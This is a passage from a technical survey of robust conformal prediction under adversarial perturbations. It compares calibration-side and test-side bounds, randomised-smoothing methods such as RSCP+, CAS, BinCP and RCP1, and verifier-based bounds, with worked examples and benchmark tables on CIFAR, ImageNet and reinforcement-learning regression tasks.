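| Label | Score at the received input | Lowest score over the inverse ball | Test-side region (lowest score at most 0.45) | Calibration-side region (received score at most 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.48 | 0.46 | out | in |
| dog | 0.70 | 0.40 | in | out |
| fox | 0.82 | 0.76 | out | out |

One version returns {dog} and the other {cat}. Both have robust coverage of at least 2/3 on average, but at most one of them is right on this photograph. A constant M would have to be at least 0.35 to cover example 2. The threshold would then be 0.80 or higher, and the region would include both cat and dog.

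Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the attacker started from an image where "dog" scored 0.40. The ordinary region would have contained "dog" on the clean image, but the calibration-side region omits it. If the photograph shows a cat, the clean score for "cat" was at least 0.46, so the ordinary region would have omitted "cat" even without an attack, but the calibration-side region includes it.

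So the test-side version and a constant M have the containment property described earlier. The calibration-side version can lack it when the ranges differ, although it still guarantees that enough examples are covered overall. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* proves that in both versions the robust region contains the ordinary region computed *at the same input*, so neither can have lower coverage than the ordinary method on clean data.

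### When the two versions agree

When M is constant, the two versions give the same region. Adding M to every calibration score raises the k-th smallest score by exactly M, which has the same effect as subtracting M from every test score.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* proves a more general result for bounds that depend only on the score, not on the particular input. Under these bounds, a score of s can rise to at most U(s), and a received score of s could have been as low as L(s). The result also requires U and L to be increasing and inverses of each other. Because U preserves the order of the calibration scores, the calibration-side threshold is U(q). On the test side, L(s(x̃, y)) ≤ q is equivalent to s(x̃, y) ≤ U(q). The regions are therefore identical, and a single bound, U(q), replaces all the separate ones. Several common ways of bounding a score with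 random noise meet these conditions. Bounds from an analysis of the network generally don't, because they depend on the input.

### Cost, size and changes of radius

The test-side version needs a bound for every label of every test input. The calibration-side version needs one bound per calibration example, for the true label only, and none afterwards. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* timed both on CIFAR-10 with 204 calibration images and 100 test images:

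| | Test-side | Calibration-side |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.15 s | 0.79 s |
| Testing | 2.93 s | 0.15 s |
| Total | 3.08 s | 0.94 s |

Even with fewer test images than calibration images, the calibration-side version was about three times as fast, because 100 images with ten classes require 1,000 bounds and the calibration set requires only 204. Per test image it was about 20 times as fast, and that is the figure that counts for a system in long use. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, would widen the gap further. (Some tools bound all the class probabilities of an image in one run, which removes the dependence on the number of classes but still leaves work to do for every image.)

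Neither version always gives smaller regions. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* reports slightly smaller regions from the test-side version in image classification, while *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* reports smaller ones from the calibration-side version. The calibration-side threshold depends only on how far attacks can raise the scores of true labels, and it makes the same allowance for every test input, however stable that input's scores are. The test-side version adapts to the input, so a photograph whose scores barely move under attack gets a region close to the ordinary one. But it also has to account for how far the scores of wrong labels might have been pushed up from lower values. If many wrong labels have loose lower bounds, the region will include many of them.

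If the radius changes, the test-side version keeps its threshold and searches a larger or smaller ball, while the calibration-side version has to recompute all n upper bounds and set a new threshold. A user could compute thresholds for several radii in advance, which works well when one radius applies to all inputs for a period.

Choosing a radius separately for each input is riskier. A defender might want a small radius for photographs from a trusted camera and a large one for uploads from strangers. On the test side, this is safe as long as each radius is large enough for its input, because coverage holds at every radius whenever the ordinary region covers the clean example. On the calibration side, each radius has its own threshold and its own set of misses, so the defender's rule could select each radius on the inputs where it fails. With two radii, the overall miss rate could then reach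 2α.

### Loose bounds and trivial regions

Exact bounds often take too long to compute, so methods use looser bounds that are still valid. Looser bounds can't reduce coverage. A lower s↓ for the test input can only add labels to the region, and higher s↑ values for the calibration data can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged. In both cases the new region contains the one that exact bounds would have given. If the computation for a calibration image runs out of time, s↑ can be set to the highest possible score and the coverage proof still holds.

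Loose bounds can make the prediction region larger. If every bound is off by 0.05, both versions behave as if the threshold were 0.05 higher. When only some bounds are loose, the effect depends on which ones and by how much. In the five-point example, loosening the upper bound of example 1 from 0.15 to 0.50 changes nothing, because the fourth smallest value is still 0.55. Loosening it to 1 moves the fourth smallest value to 0.90, and the region for the photograph then contains all three labels. On the test side, the photograph's region gains "cat" if the lower bound for that label drops from 0.46 to 0.44.

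Underestimating how much a perturbation can raise the score may make the regions smaller, but it removes the coverage guarantee. If a score can rise by 0.20 and the defender allows for only 0.15, some examples that were covered before the perturbation may no longer be covered. The highest score that a simulated attack finds can't replace a certified upper bound, because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation.

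A looser bound can only add labels to the region, so high coverage doesn't show that a method is good. When no scores are tied, the ordinary method exceeds its target coverage by at most 1/(n + 1), but *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* points out that the robust guarantee has no such upper limit, because the adversary may perturb each input differently. Coverage of 99% with a 90% target usually means the regions are larger than necessary.

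The region can become trivial, meaning that it contains every label. A score of one minus the class probability never exceeds 1, so adding a constant M to the threshold q gives the trivial region once q + M reaches 1. In the running example, that happens at M = 0.38. If the calibration scores are replaced by their upper bounds, with n = 99 and α = 0.1, the region is trivial for every test input when ten or more of the bounds equal 1, because the 90th smallest is then also 1. If the test scores are bounded instead, the region can be trivial for one input and small for the next. It is trivial when every label has a probability of at least 0.38 at some possible clean input, which can differ between labels.

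A user can't tell from trivial regions alone whether the model is fragile or the bounds are loose. If an attacker can drive the true label's probability to zero on 15% of inputs, then with enough calibration data even exact upper bounds will almost always give a calibration-side threshold of 1, and the remedy is a different model or score. If the strongest attacks the user can find barely change the scores, loose bounds are the more likely cause, and tighter ones may make the regions small enough to be useful.

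## Computing the bound by randomised smoothing

Gendler and colleagues compute their smoothed score by randomised smoothing, and call their method randomised smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). The system adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their scores. This average provably changes slowly as the input changes, however erratic the network is. The bound has hardly changed since 2022, and most later work tries to reduce the drawbacks of estimating the average from a limited number of noisy copies.

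### Why the averaged score changes slowly

Take any score s(x, y) between 0 and 1, such as one minus the class probability, and define the smoothed score

S(x, y) = E[s(x + ε, y)].

Here ε is Gaussian noise, so every coordinate of it is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose "cat" has a smoothed score of 0.62, averaged over noisy copies of a clean photograph, and an adversary moves the photograph by an ℓ2 distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. This average score rises most if the scores are high exactly where the shift raises the cloud's probability density by the largest factor. With Gaussian noise, that factor grows steadily in the direction of the shift. The worst score function is therefore 1 on the far side of some plane perpendicular to the shift and 0 on the near side.

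Now only the position along the shift matters, and Gaussian noise in a single direction is an ordinary normal variable. Measure distances in units of σ. For the average to be 0.62, the plane has to lie 0.31 behind the clean photograph, because a standard normal variable exceeds −0.31 with probability 0.62. If r/σ = 0.5, the shift carries the cloud another 0.5 past the plane. The new average is the probability of exceeding −0.81, which is 0.79. In general,

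S(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x, y)) + r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(S(x̃, y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(S(x, y)) + r/σ.

So the score Φ⁻¹(S) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the input under the ℓ2 norm, whatever the network. A perturbation of norm at most r can therefore raise the score by at most M = r/σ, and adding M to the threshold gives robust coverage by the two-step proof above.

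On the original scale, a threshold of 0.62 becomes 0.79, so a label needs an average probability of 0.21 instead of 0.38 to be included. The allowance is largest for scores near the middle of the range. At r/σ = 0.5, an average of 0.10 can rise to 0.22, one of 0.50 to 0.69, and one of 0.90 to 0.96. The raised threshold never reaches 1, so with exact averages the formula alone never makes the region trivial.

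The derivation doesn't use the network's structure or weights, so it works for a model that the defender can only query. It also doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The drawback is that the noise is much larger than the attack. Gendler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 radius of 0.125 requires σ = 0.25 for a ratio of radius to σ of 0.5. Across the 3,072 values in an image, noise at that level has an ℓ2 length of about 13.9, roughly 110 times that of the attack. A network trained only on clean images performs poorly on images this noisy, so most of the experiments below use networks trained on noisy images.

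### The error that RSCP left out

Computing S exactly would require scoring infinitely many noisy copies, so in practice one computes a Monte Carlo estimate by drawing N copies and averaging their scores. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that RSCP uses this estimate as if it were the true average, which invalidates the method's guarantee.

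Estimating the averages preserves the coverage guarantee on clean data, because independent noise added to exchangeable inputs leaves the estimated scores exchangeable. But the inequality between clean and perturbed inputs holds only for the true averages. Estimates can violate it by chance, for example when the estimate at the perturbed input is above its true average and the estimate at the clean input is below. With 256 copies, the standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.03, which helps to explain why RSCP maintained its coverage in experiments.

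Yan and colleagues' correction, RSCP+, takes the estimate itself as the score. This avoids having to bound the error of every calibration score at once, which is difficult. Only two errors remain, both for the test example with its true label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of quantities between 0 and 1, limits each of them to

b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − β. The method then has these steps.

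1. Calibrate in the usual way on the estimated scores, but at the stricter level 1 − α + 2β. Call the threshold q. The clean test estimate is at most q with at least that probability.
2. The true average at the clean input is then at most q + b, except with probability β.
3. No permitted perturbation can raise the true average above Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ).
4. The estimate at the perturbed input exceeds its own true average by at most b, except with probability β.

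A label therefore enters the region if its estimated score at the received input is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ) + b.

The miss rates add up to (α − 2β) + β + β = α. Step 4 applies to a single perturbed input that the adversary fixes before the system draws its noise, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who knows the noise.

With β = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 99 calibration examples, step 1 requires rank ⌈100 × 0.902⌉ = 91. Suppose the 91st smallest score is 0.63 and r/σ = 0.5:

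| Noisy copies N | Error margin b | Final threshold | Average probability needed for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.898 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.830 | 0.170 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.797 | 0.203 |

With 256 copies, a label needs an average probability of only 0.6% to be included, so on a ten-class problem the region could easily contain all ten labels. If the 91st score had been 0.65, the threshold would have exceeded 1 and every region would have contained every label. Allowing for the attack raises the threshold from 0.63 to about 0.80, and allowing for sampling error accounts for the rest of the increase. Because b is inversely proportional to the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many runs of the network.

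### From trivial regions to useful ones

Yan and colleagues confirmed this experimentally by applying RSCP+ to three image datasets with β = 0.001, 256 noisy copies and r/σ = 0.5 (r = 0.125 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet). With the standard scores, every region was trivial.

Their main remedy, post-training transformation (PTT), changes the score without retraining the network. Adding M to the threshold admits extra true labels, and their share is roughly M times the density of scores just above the threshold. The same M therefore admits fewer extra labels when few scores lie there. PTT reduces the density in that region in two stages.

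1. It replaces each score by its rank among the scores of 500 further labelled examples, divided by 500. True-label scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. It passes the rank u through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(u − 0.9)/T)) with T = 1/400.

The transformation maps a rank of 0.89 to 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 to 0.98, leaving only about 0.5% of clean true-label scores between 0.27 and 0.73. Because it never reverses the order of two scores, it loses no information that ordinary conformal prediction would use. The transformation has to come before the smoothing, since applying such a steep curve afterwards would destroy the Lipschitz bound. The smoothing then spreads the scores out again somewhat, so the benefit isn't guaranteed, and Yan and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which PTT may not help.

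Robust conformal training (RCT) changes the network instead. During training it splits each batch of examples into a calibration part and a prediction part, and runs a differentiable imitation of the whole method on them, including the noise and the raised threshold. The network then learns to reduce both misses and region size. Average region sizes, with one minus the class probability as the underlying score, were:

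| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ alone | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| with PTT | 2.29 | 26.06 | 1,000 |
| with PTT and RCT | 2.29 | 18.30 | – |
| with PTT and a tighter error bound | – | – | 59.12 |

The tighter error bound is the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a smaller margin when the noisy scores vary little. On ImageNet it turned a trivial region into a usable one. RCT helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. With another common score, which sums the probabilities of all labels ranked above the candidate, RCT made the CIFAR-10 regions slightly larger (2.82 labels instead of 2.69).

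Using more noisy copies also makes the prediction sets smaller. Going from 256 to 4,096 copies took sixteen times the computation and reduced the average CIFAR-10 set with PTT by a fifth, from 2.29 to 1.82 labels. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* criticises these experiments for using 5,250 of the 10,000 labelled test images for tuning and calibration, far more than a user with few labels would have.

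### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

The bound behind RSCP uses only the mean of the noisy scores, so it must allow for the worst function with that mean, which takes only the values 0 and 1. Real noisy scores are often very different. If "cat" scores exactly 0.62 on every noisy copy of a photograph, a small shift can't raise the average, but the bound still allows it to rise to 0.79.

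The method of *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, called CAS, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores. Choose cut-offs 0 = b₁ < b₂ < … < bₘ = 1 and let pⱼ be the share of noisy copies with a score of at most bⱼ. The event "score at most bⱼ" is a yes-or-no function of the noisy input, so a perturbation can lower its probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ) at worst. Combining these bounds gives

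S(x̃, y) ≤ 1 − Σ (bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ), summed over j = 2, …, m − 1.

Suppose half of the noisy copies score 0.52 and the other half 0.72, so the mean is again 0.62. At r/σ = 0.5, the share of low scores can fall from 0.50 to 0.31. With cut-offs at these two values, the bound is 0.31 × 0.52 + 0.69 × 0.72, or about 0.66, compared with 0.79 from the mean alone. If every noisy score is either 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal.

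CAS also handles sampling error differently from RSCP+. It works on the calibration side and sets aside a total error probability η, half for the bounds on the n calibration examples and half for the estimates for the test input's possible labels. It calibrates at level 1 − α + η. Without a correction for sampling error, CAS gave smaller regions than RSCP at every radius tested, with the advantage reaching a factor of two or three at the larger radii. With the correction and 10,000 noisy copies per image, RSCP's regions on CIFAR-10 soon grew to include almost all ten labels, while CAS's stayed small.

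CAS extended the approach to binary inputs. The noise flips each 0 with one probability and each 1 with another, so that a sparse record doesn't fill up with random 1s. Computing the worst case takes little work. If the adversary can add at most a bits and delete at most d, the calculation only has to consider a + d + 1 groups of noisy inputs, because the relative gain is constant within each group. For the malware author, who can make ten additions and no deletions, there are 11 groups.

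On ImageNet, however, dividing the error probability among 1,000 labels makes every margin wide. At 90% coverage with 2,000 copies, corrected CAS returned all 1,000 labels.

### Counting noisy copies instead of averaging scores

PTT had already pushed most scores close to 0 or 1. In 2025, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* introduced BinCP, which makes the scores fully binary by recording only whether each noisy copy's score is below a cut-off. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, it works as follows.

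1. Fix a share p, say 0.6.
2. For each calibration example, find the cut-off that 60% of its noisy copies meet, in other words the 60th percentile of its noisy scores for the true label.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these 99 percentiles as the cut-off τ for everyone.
4. Compute the lowest share that a permitted perturbation can leave, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ). At r/σ = 0.5 this is 0.40.
5. Return every label for which at least 40% of the received input's noisy copies score τ or less.

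The percentiles are themselves scores, so the ordinary argument applies. With probability at least 0.9, at least 60% of the clean test input's noisy copies meet the cut-off for the true label. When they do, no permitted perturbation can reduce that share below 40%. Step 4 computes the single bound that replaces all the separate ones. The original score also no longer has to lie between 0 and 1.

Sampling error still matters, but a yes-or-no count has an exact error bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually much narrower than the bounds available for general averages. In one simulation, the interval had a smaller error with 100 samples than the Bernstein bound with 250, but the correction remains substantial. With 99 calibration examples, ten labels, 150 noisy copies and a total error probability of 1%, the share of noisy copies that must meet the cut-off for a label to be included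 falls from 40% to roughly 13%. A wrong label whose noisy copies almost never meet the cut-off is still excluded.

The paper reports that about 150 copies are enough for small regions on CIFAR-10, whereas the earlier methods needed around 10,000. Even with 2,000 copies for both methods, BinCP gave the smaller regions. These are average sizes on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25:

| Radius | CAS, 90% | BinCP, 90% | CAS, 95% | BinCP, 95% |
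|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 3.31 | 2.55 |
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.37 | 3.87 | 2.86 | 9.66 | 3.89 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |

The gap is small at modest radii and 90% coverage, but grows substantially as the radius or the coverage increases. BinCP is also less affected by a mismatch between the training noise and the smoothing noise. With smoothing at σ = 0.25 and a network trained at 0.12, CAS returned all ten labels even at a radius of 0.06, while BinCP returned an average of 4.9. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, BinCP produced smaller regions than RSCP+ with PTT.

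BinCP can avoid sampling error against an ℓ1 adversary. With noise spread uniformly over an interval of width 2λ, a perturbation of ℓ1 length r changes the share of copies that meet the cut-off by at most r/(2λ). For λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a share of 0.6 can fall no lower than 0.5. One version of this noise has few enough possible values to enumerate, so the share can be computed exactly. The region is then a fixed function of the input, and containment holds even against an adversary who moves last. This version gave much smaller regions against ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 than Gaussian noise did.

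### One noisy copy per input

Even 150 runs of a large network for each photograph are too many for most uses. Zargarbashi and colleagues showed in 2025 that one run can be enough. Their method, RCP1, doesn't estimate an average or a share at all. It applies the bound to the coverage probability itself:

1. Replace the target 1 − α by the stricter level Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ). For a target of 0.9 and r/σ = 0.5, this is Φ(1.28 + 0.5) = 0.963.
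2. Add one random draw of noise to each calibration input, and compute the score of the noisy input with its true label.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold q, where k is the stricter level times n + 1, rounded up. With n = 99 this is ⌈96.3⌉ = 97.
4. Add one fresh draw of noise to the received input, and return every label whose score is at most q.

Apart from the noise and the rank, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. On clean inputs, the noisy examples are exchangeable, so coverage is at least 0.963. It remains to prove that an attack can't reduce coverage below 0.9.

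Fix the calibration data, their noise, and one test example. Let c be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the region at the clean input contains the true label. Whether a noisy input's score is at most q is once more a yes-or-no matter. So at any permitted x̃ the probability is at least

g(c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ).

The value of c differs between examples, and we know only that its average is at least 0.963. If c were 0.963 for every example, the proof would be complete, because g(0.963) = 0.9. But the average could come from a mix of easy photographs with c near 1 and hard ones with a much lower c, and the attack lowers c more for the hard ones.

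The shape of g settles the matter. Its slope at c is exp(u·r/σ − (r/σ)²/2) with u = Φ⁻¹(c), which grows as c grows, so g is convex. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), and hence

average of g(c) ≥ g(average of c) ≥ g(0.963) = 0.9.

Differences between examples can therefore only help the defender. If half of the examples have c = 1 and the other half have c = 0.926, the average is 0.963. An attack leaves the first half at 1 and cannot reduce the second half below 0.83, so the average stays at about 0.91 or higher.

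This guarantee applies to average coverage, not to each photograph. RSCP+ and BinCP have the containment property, apart from the small allowance for sampling error. With RCP1, the attack can make a miss more likely on many examples, as long as overall coverage stays above 90%. RCP1 may also give the same photograph regions of quite different sizes from one query to the next, and Zargarbashi and colleagues found that this variation was clearly larger than with BinCP.

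The stricter level also requires more calibration data. With 99 examples, the highest usable rank is 99, which corresponds to a level of 0.99 and a ratio r/σ of about 1.04. For any larger ratio, the threshold is infinite. The CIFAR-10 tests used about 205 calibration images. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.37, the method needed about 350, so every region contained all ten labels.

The ImageNet results with a ResNet, σ = 0.5 and a 90% target were:

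| Radius | Average number of labels | Coverage on clean images | Regions with at most 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 92.1% | 43% |
| 0.12 | 18.2 | 93.6% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 96.4% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 98.9% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 99.8% | 6% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

At radius 0.25 the ratio is 0.5, and the measured clean coverage of 96.4% is almost exactly the 96.3% that step 1 sets. Region sizes vary widely. At that radius the mean is 34 labels out of 1,000, but 43% of the regions have ten or fewer. A user who needs short lists most of the time, and can send the other cases to a person, may find this acceptable.

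On the same ImageNet setup, BinCP needed between 64 and 128 copies per image to match these sizes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it needed about 70 copies with σ = 0.25 and between 150 and 200 with σ = 0.5. With more copies than this, BinCP's regions are smaller, by 1.3 labels with 200 copies at σ = 0.25.

Using one copy per image instead of many saves a lot of time. Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran a heavier system, in which a diffusion model with 552 million parameters removes noise from the image before a vision transformer classifies it. On one H100 graphics processor, this system took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images with one copy each and 71 minutes with 128 copies each. The saving leaves time to run a better network, since the heavier system with one copy per image took considerably less time than BinCP with an ordinary ResNet.

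The argument applies unchanged to numerical intervals because it concerns only whether the region covers the true answer. In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues extended the one-copy idea to other losses, including a variant that uses many copies of each calibration input but still only one of each test input.

### Choosing a method and a noise level

The noise level σ matters as much as the method because it determines both how much the attack can achieve and how well the network still works. BinCP's CIFAR-10 results suggest that a defender with 2,000 copies can start with a σ of roughly half the radius. At a radius of 0.25, noise of 0.12 and 0.25 gave almost the same region size (2.37 and 2.39 labels), as did noise of 0.25 and 0.50 at a radius of 0.50 (3.48 and 3.52). At smaller radii, the lower noise level in each pair was better. In the tests with the cumulative score, the regions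 contained every label once the radius reached about three times σ. RCP1 needs more noise, with σ about equal to the radius, unless the calibration set is large.

Gaussian noise gives the same bound for an ℓ1 ball as for an ℓ2 ball of equal radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.55 contains all perturbations in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01. At that ℓ2 radius, BinCP with σ = 0.5 should return around four labels. On 224 × 224 ImageNet images, covering an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.9, far larger than any used in these experiments.

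RSCP+ and CAS have little left to recommend them for attacks on test inputs, although the comparisons that favour BinCP come from its own developers. The remaining options are:

| Network runs per test input | Perturbation | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ2 or ℓ1 | RCP1 | Target coverage on average over fresh noise; a given example may become less likely to be covered |
| About 150 to 2,000 | ℓ2, ℓ1 or bit flips | BinCP | A covered example stays covered at any perturbation chosen before the noise, apart from a small allowance for sampling error |
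| One for each possible noise value | ℓ1 | BinCP with enumerated noise | A covered example stays covered at every perturbation, whenever the adversary chooses it |

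## Computing the bound from the network itself

A defender who has the network's weights can calculate directly, without random noise, how far a perturbation can move the score. The defender can either analyse an existing network around each input with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, or build the network so that its output can't change quickly anywhere. Both methods always give the same region for the same input, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses the perturbation after everything else is fixed.

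### Passing a whole ball through the network

A typical neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier carries a whole set of inputs through these steps instead of just one.

Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, each of which the adversary may change by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1). The network has one ReLU layer and one output:

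h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2), z = 5h₁ − 5h₂ − 2.8.

The probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On the clean input h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0 and z = 1.2, so the probability is 0.77 and the score for "cat" is 0.23. The simplest verifier, interval propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value of every quantity:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 between −0.2 and 0.2.
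3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2.
4. z is at least 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.2 − 2.8 = −0.8 and at most 5 × 1.0 − 0 − 2.8 = 2.2.

The score for "cat" is therefore between 0.10 and 0.69. The upper limit is valid but higher than necessary, because step 4 combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no single input can meet both requirements.

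Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Because the ReLU has a bend, the method encloses it between straight lines. For t between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, ReLU(t) is at most 0.5t + 0.1. Substituting this for h₂ gives

z ≥ 5(x₁ + x₂) − 5(0.5(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) + 0.1) − 2.8 = 2.5x₁ + 7.5x₂ − 2.8,

which is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals −0.3. For an ℓ2 ball, the last step instead takes the value at the centre and subtracts the radius times the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients, so the method handles several norms. CROWN is a widely used algorithm of this kind. Lyu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that it is always tighter than interval propagation if one chooses the lines suitably.

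| Method | Lowest z | Highest score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.8 | 0.69 |
| Linear bound propagation | −0.3 | 0.57 |
| Exact | 0.2 | 0.45 |

A verifier is complete if it can compute the exact row. It is sound but incomplete if its bounds are always valid but may be loose. In the toy network, a complete verifier can treat the cases t ≥ 0 and t < 0 separately, because the network is linear in each. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can give more than 10¹⁵. Exact verification is NP-hard, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), so no known method is fast on every network. The coverage proofs need only valid bounds, so a sound but incomplete verifier is enough.

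### From output bounds to prediction regions

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses these output bounds in both the test-side and calibration-side methods. For a classifier whose score is one minus the class probability, the lower bound on the score is one minus the highest possible probability, and the upper bound is one minus the lowest.

With more than two classes, the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities. A label's probability rises with its own output and falls with every other, so setting that label's output to its lower limit and all the others to their upper limits gives a valid lower bound on the probability. This adds some looseness, because a single perturbation may not be able to produce all of these values at once.

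For numerical outcomes, the method builds on conformalised quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019. Instead of one forecast, two models predict a low quantile lo(x) and a high quantile hi(x) of the outcome, for example the 5% and 95% quantiles. The score is

s(x, y) = max{lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)},

the distance by which y falls outside the band, or a negative number if y is inside. The ordinary region is the interval from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q. It can be narrow for predictable inputs and wide for others, whereas f(x) ± q always has the same width.

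Suppose the quantile band for tomorrow's temperature runs from 14.8 to 18.2 degrees and q = 0.3, so the ordinary interval is 14.5 to 18.5. A verifier shows that over the permitted inputs the low quantile stays between 14.5 and 15.2 and the high quantile between 17.8 and 18.7. The test-side method subtracts q from the lower limit of 14.5 and adds it to the upper limit of 18.7, which gives an interval of 14.2 to 19.0.

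The calibration-side method uses the inner limits. If this were a calibration day with an actual temperature of 19, the clean score would be 19 − 18.2 = 0.8, and the score's upper bound would be 19 − 17.8 = 1.2.

### Results with a verifier

The image experiments in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The verifier was either CROWN or α-CROWN, a slower variant that gives tighter bounds, and both ran in auto_LiRPA, a library for computing linear bounds. The networks were small, with two to four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Their test accuracy was 76.5% on CIFAR-10, 55.7% on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on TinyImageNet. Each of the 50 random splits had 4,500 calibration images and 5,000 test images, and the target coverage was 90%. The competing method, RSCP+, used 1,024 noisy copies of each image.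 Projected gradient attacks perturbed every test image within an ℓ2 radius of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: coverage, labels | CIFAR-100: coverage, labels | TinyImageNet: coverage, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8%, 1.72 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.36 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
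| Verifier, test side | 98.6%, 4.45 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verifier, calibration side | 99.5%, 5.02 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

The verifier gave the smallest robust regions on average, but its advantage is clear only on CIFAR-10. PTT produced reasonable regions on some splits and returned every label on others. Its 95% confidence intervals for average region size were therefore wide, at 26.4 ± 9.7 labels on CIFAR-100 and 90.6 ± 20.1 on TinyImageNet, and both include the verifier's averages. The verifier's intervals were below ± 0.4 labels on every dataset, which matters to a user who calibrates only once.

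The prediction regions were still large for such a small attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the ordinary method's coverage by only about two percentage points, but protecting against it raised the average region size from 1.72 to 4.45 labels and coverage to 98.6%. The bounds therefore allowed for much larger score changes than the attack produced, and most of that difference is probably due to loose bounds.

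A second CIFAR-10 test used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Under attack, the ordinary method covered 87.2% of images with an average of 1.74 labels, the test-side method covered 94.7% with 2.26, and the calibration-side method covered 93.1% with 2.34. Smoothing can also handle this radius, because the ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.055. BinCP averaged 1.84 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.06, but it used a larger network trained on noisy images.

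The regression tests used three simulated games from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. In Adversary, agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an opponent. In Spread, three agents cooperate to cover three landmarks, and in Push an opponent tries to keep an agent away from one. Given the starting positions, a three-layer network predicted the 5% and 95% quantiles of the total reward over five steps. The attack could change each input coordinate by up to the stated radius. Each cell gives coverage under attack and the average interval length:

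| Game | Radius | Ordinary | Verifier, test side | Verifier, calibration side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1%, 0.480 | 92.8%, 0.605 | 91.0%, 0.534 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 74.5%, 0.490 | 98.5%, 0.855 | 96.6%, 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 86.4%, 0.595 | 92.9%, 0.690 | 90.8%, 0.663 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 76.8%, 0.612 | 99.1%, 0.992 | 97.7%, 1.054 |
| Push | 0.01 | 89.1%, 0.643 | 91.7%, 0.687 | 90.5%, 0.674 |
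| Push | 0.04 | 84.1%, 0.652 | 96.1%, 0.800 | 92.4%, 0.795 |

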